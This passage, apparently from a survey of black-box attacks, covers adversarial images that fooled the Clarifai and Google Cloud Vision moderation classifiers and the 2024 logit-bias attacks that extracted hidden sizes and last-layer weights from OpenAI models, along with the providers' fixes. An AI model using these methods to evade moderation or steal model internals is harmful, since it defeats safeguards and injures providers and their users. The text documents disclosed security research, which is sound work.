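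Attackers can also use copies of the victim. Chen and colleagues tested QueryNet, which trains several copies during the attack and uses them to choose its queries. After 2,500 queries, it reduced the accuracy of the network protected by AAA to 49.63%, compared with 80.59% for Square. The false margins still gave considerable protection, since the undefended network's accuracy fell to 0.03%. But QueryNet was the most damaging attack they reported against the simpler version of AAA on CIFAR-10 at that limit on changes to the picture. This suggests that altered scores protect a network less well when the attacker can learn from a copy.

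## What has been observed on deployed services

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the researchers ran the victim model themselves and knew what its scores meant. A commercial provider decides what its service returns and may not explain it. Researchers have attacked several such services, but most of these attacks used only part of the method. Bhagoji and colleagues used both parts, logit recovery and gradient estimation, in their test on Clarifai, a company that sells image-recognition models.

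### Clarifai

Bhagoji and colleagues attacked two of Clarifai's models. One flags pictures that are "not safe for work" (NSFW), and the other sorts pictures for content moderation, with categories such as "drug" and "safe". For each picture, the service returned confidence scores for all categories, which added up to 1. The attackers took the logarithms of these scores and estimated the gradient of the difference between two logits. They changed pixel values in random groups to reduce the number of queries.

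Against the NSFW model, the attack succeeded on 20 of 21 images (95.2%), taking about 200 queries and roughly a minute per image. For the content moderation model, Bhagoji and colleagues show a photograph of a white drug and a syringe, which the model labelled "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. After 197 queries, the model labelled the altered version "safe" with a confidence of 0.67, although a person can still see the drugs. The attack could change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

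An attack of 200 queries would have cost about 50 cents at Clarifai's price at the time, which Ilyas and colleagues give as at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. Clarifai's customers use the same models to moderate their websites. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore sign up as an ordinary customer, prepare a picture and use it against any other customer.

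The success rate is uncertain because the researchers tested only 21 images and did not draw them at random. Even if they had, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of 76%. They report no run on Clarifai with plain probabilities, so the test does not show how much the logarithm contributed.

The NSFW model was also a favourable case for logit recovery. Ilyas and colleagues describe it as a binary classifier, so an attacker can recover the difference between the logits whether the service uses a softmax or a sigmoid. The model has no other classes whose tiny probabilities could cause errors.

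Clarifai's output was probably quite precise as well, with more than two decimals. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the probabilities of their own undefended models to two decimals and left the attack's settings unchanged, no gradient-estimation attack succeeded more than 28.0% of the time. The success rate on Clarifai was much higher, which suggests that the confidence of 1.0 for the drug photograph was rounded for print.

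### Google Cloud Vision

Google Cloud Vision was a harder target because its scores could not be converted into logits. Ilyas and colleagues write that the scores seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits. The number of labels the service returned varied by image, and Google did not publish the full set.

The service labelled one of the altered pictures "dog" (91%), "dog like mammal" (87%), "snow" (84%) and "arctic" (70%), followed by five more labels with scores from 67% down to 50%. The nine scores total 634%, so they cannot come from a softmax over the labels. An attacker also can't centre the scores' logarithms over all the classes without knowing how many labels the service left out.

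If the scores come from separate sigmoids, the logits are 2.31 for "dog" and 1.66 for "snow". That is a difference of 0.65, compared with only 0.08 if the scores are treated as softmax probabilities. The output doesn't show which calculation is right, or whether Google adjusted the scores in some other way.

Ilyas and colleagues worked with the scores directly. Estimating how to raise a score doesn't require logits, as long as the score rises with the model's confidence. They wanted the service to label a picture of skiers as a dog, but "dog" was not among the labels for the original picture, so they used their attack for truncated output, starting from a picture of a dog. The final picture looked like the skiers, and the service's top label was "dog". Each colour value could change by up to 10% of its range, twice the limit in their laboratory tests.

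The paper shows only this one targeted example and gives no success rate for the service. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that the example took about 170 gradient estimates and 20,000 queries. An earlier version of the work, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), also shows one untargeted example, a picture of a rifle. The attack lowered the highest score among all gun-related labels, because replacing one of these labels with another would not have been a real mistake.

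Later tests used more images. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tested SimBA, the random search described earlier, on 50 random images. To remove the original top three labels, the attack minimised the highest of their three scores. It succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 other image models to prepare its images and needed an average of 2.9 queries per image.

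| Service and attack | Images | Success | Queries per image | Takes logarithms of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai NSFW, gradient estimation | 21 | 95.2% | about 200 | Yes |
| Google, targeted gradient estimation | 1 shown | No rate given | about 20,000 (estimate) | No |
| Google, random search | 50 | about 70% | up to 5,000 | No |
| Google, 20 surrogate models | 100 | 91% | 2.9 | No |

The success rates are not directly comparable because the last attack had an easier goal than removing three labels. It counted any change in the top label as a success, even if the new label meant nearly the same thing. Still, its low query count makes it doubtful that an attacker would choose gradient estimation for an untargeted attack on a service of this kind. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* gives a price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries. At that price, attacking the skier picture would have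 cost about $30, and 2.9 queries cost less than half a cent.

Other models may help less with targeted attacks. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai that used images prepared entirely on other models, and only 18% of its targeted examples worked.

### Why a language model's logits reveal its size

Language models also end in a softmax. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a logit for every token that could come next. Its vocabulary, the full set of tokens, therefore corresponds to the set of classes in a classifier. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives vocabulary sizes of 32,000 tokens for the LLaMA models and about 100,000 for GPT-4.

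The last layer computes all these logits from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden vector:

z = W h

Here h is the hidden vector and W is a matrix of weights with one row per token. The length of h, called the hidden size, is between 4,096 and 8,192 in the LLaMA models. It limits how the logits can vary, because every list of 32,000 logits is a linear combination of the same few thousand columns of W.

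Finlayson and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that has three tokens and a hidden vector with one entry. The table uses weights of 4, 0 and −1 and shows the output for three prompts that lead to different hidden values.

| Hidden value | Logits | Probabilities | Mean-centred logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 0, −1 | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | 3, −1, −2 |
| 0.5 | 2, 0, −0.5 | 0.821, 0.111, 0.067 | 1.5, −0.5, −1 |
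| −1 | −4, 0, 1 | 0.005, 0.268, 0.727 | −3, 1, 2 |

Someone who sees only the probabilities can compute the last column. Every row in it is a multiple of 3, −1, −2, although the entries differ from the true logits because the weights do not average zero. Plotted as points, the rows lie on one line, so the hidden size must be 1. If the hidden size were 2, the points would spread over a plane.

Removing the additive constant matters here too, because it changes from prompt to prompt and so usually adds one dimension. In the toy model, the uncentred log-probabilities are −0.02, −4.02, −5.02 for the first prompt and −0.20, −2.20, −2.70 for the second, and neither list is a multiple of the other. Centring removes the extra dimension even when the mean logit is not near zero, and so does subtracting the log-probability of one reference token.

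Measuring a model's hidden dimension from its logits requires more tokens in its vocabulary than hidden dimensions. Language models easily meet this requirement, but a ten-class image network with hundreds of features does not, so its logits can vary in every direction and can't be used to determine the number of features.

The researchers collect a model's outputs for several thousand prompts and calculate the singular values of the resulting table, which measure how much the outputs vary along each independent direction. Rounding errors keep the values from reaching exactly zero, but they fall sharply after the last real dimension. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models whose number of dimensions they knew. For five, the count was correct or off by one. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 dimensions instead of 768 because the model hardly used the other 11.

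The same calculation recovers the last layer's weights, W, but again only in part. In the toy model, doubling every weight and halving every hidden value leaves all the outputs unchanged. With a longer hidden vector, an attacker can recover W only up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix.

### What researchers recovered from OpenAI's models

In early 2024, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias setting let customers add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax, for instance to discourage the model from using certain words. Customers could get around the five-token limit by using this setting to move other tokens into the top five, then correcting for the number they had added. Carlini and colleagues recovered logits this way with 23 bits of precision, an error of roughly one part in eight million, up to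 the usual additive constant.

They ran the attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
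| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage. After allowing for the unknown square matrix, they found a typical error of 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, in their tests on open models, the weights of a randomly initialised model differed from the true ones by about 0.02. They did not try to recover the last layers of the other three models, to keep those weights secure, and they withheld the sizes of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models at OpenAI's request.

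Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness independently. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values of these outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but the researchers think the true hidden size is 4,096, because hidden sizes are usually powers of two or sums of them, and corrupted outputs can only make the measured size larger. About 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference.

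This estimate is weaker than the results for ada and babbage because no one with access to the model has publicly confirmed it. The measurement gives an upper limit of about 4,650, and the figure of 4,096 is inferred from widths common in other models. Finlayson and colleagues also guess that the model has around 7 billion parameters, since most known models of that width do. They acknowledge that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, could have many more.

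Unlike Carlini and colleagues, they found that the interface gave different answers to the same query. They treated the answers as coming from a small set of slightly different copies of the model and used the difference between two unaltered log-probabilities to tell the copies apart. This made the attack more expensive. They put the cost for gpt-3.5-turbo at under $1,000, but their table gives estimates of $2,724 for the method that handles varying answers, assuming four copies, and $512 for the stable method, which requires identical answers.

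These measurements can also identify a model, because each model's outputs occupy their own low-dimensional space. An output from one training stage of a small open model did not fit the space of the stages just before or after it. Customers could use this to check whether a provider had quietly changed a model, and providers might welcome it as a way to test whether a competitor was selling a copy of theirs.

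### Weights are not input gradients

These attacks confirm that logit recovery works on commercial language models, but they do not estimate gradients with respect to the input. An attacker can slightly change one colour value in a picture sent to Clarifai, whereas a language model accepts only whole tokens, which cannot be changed slightly. Carlini and colleagues call finite differences intractable for this reason. Earlier researchers had used them to copy entire networks, but only small ones with a simple structure and numerical inputs.

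Knowing the last layer is not enough to compute the gradient, because backpropagation also needs the earlier layers. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their attack to those layers. They write that learning the last layer appears to have no immediate practical consequences, though it might make other attacks easier.

### How the providers responded

Carlini and colleagues informed the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI appears to have started returning log-probabilities calculated before any logit bias is applied. Customers could still use the bias to influence the text, but it no longer brought hidden tokens into the list of returned log-probabilities.

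This restriction stops the attack that needs the fewest queries, but attackers can still recover logits because a bias affects which token the model produces, and that choice depends on the logits. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the best method that used no log-probabilities recovered logits with 18 bits of precision. It took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the 0.25 needed by the blocked attack. Finlayson and colleagues argue that the protection is weaker than this difference suggests. Once an attacker has mapped a model's output space, they can calculate all the logits for an output from those of about as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions. For gpt-3.5-turbo, this would reduce the queries needed for each further output by a factor of about 25.

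Removing logit bias would be more effective, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But customers use logit bias to control what a model writes. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of that control. They also suggest adding noise to the logits, which would make them somewhat less useful, or adding false dimensions to the last layer so that the model appears wider than it is. Changing the architecture so that the logits no longer lie in a low-dimensional space would also work, but Finlayson and colleagues consider this the most expensive option because the provider would have to train a new model.

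The results show that particular interfaces leaked information in early 2024, but not whether those that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic offer in late 2026 also do. A provider can change which log-probabilities it returns, and for which models, at any time. The image tests are even older, and a service may have since replaced both its model and the scores it returns.

Authorised tests also do not show how often anyone misuses such interfaces. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic of large campaigns that used many accounts to copy the reasoning, coding and tool-use abilities of Anthropic's models. This kind of copying involves training another model on the written answers collected, which requires neither probabilities nor logits.
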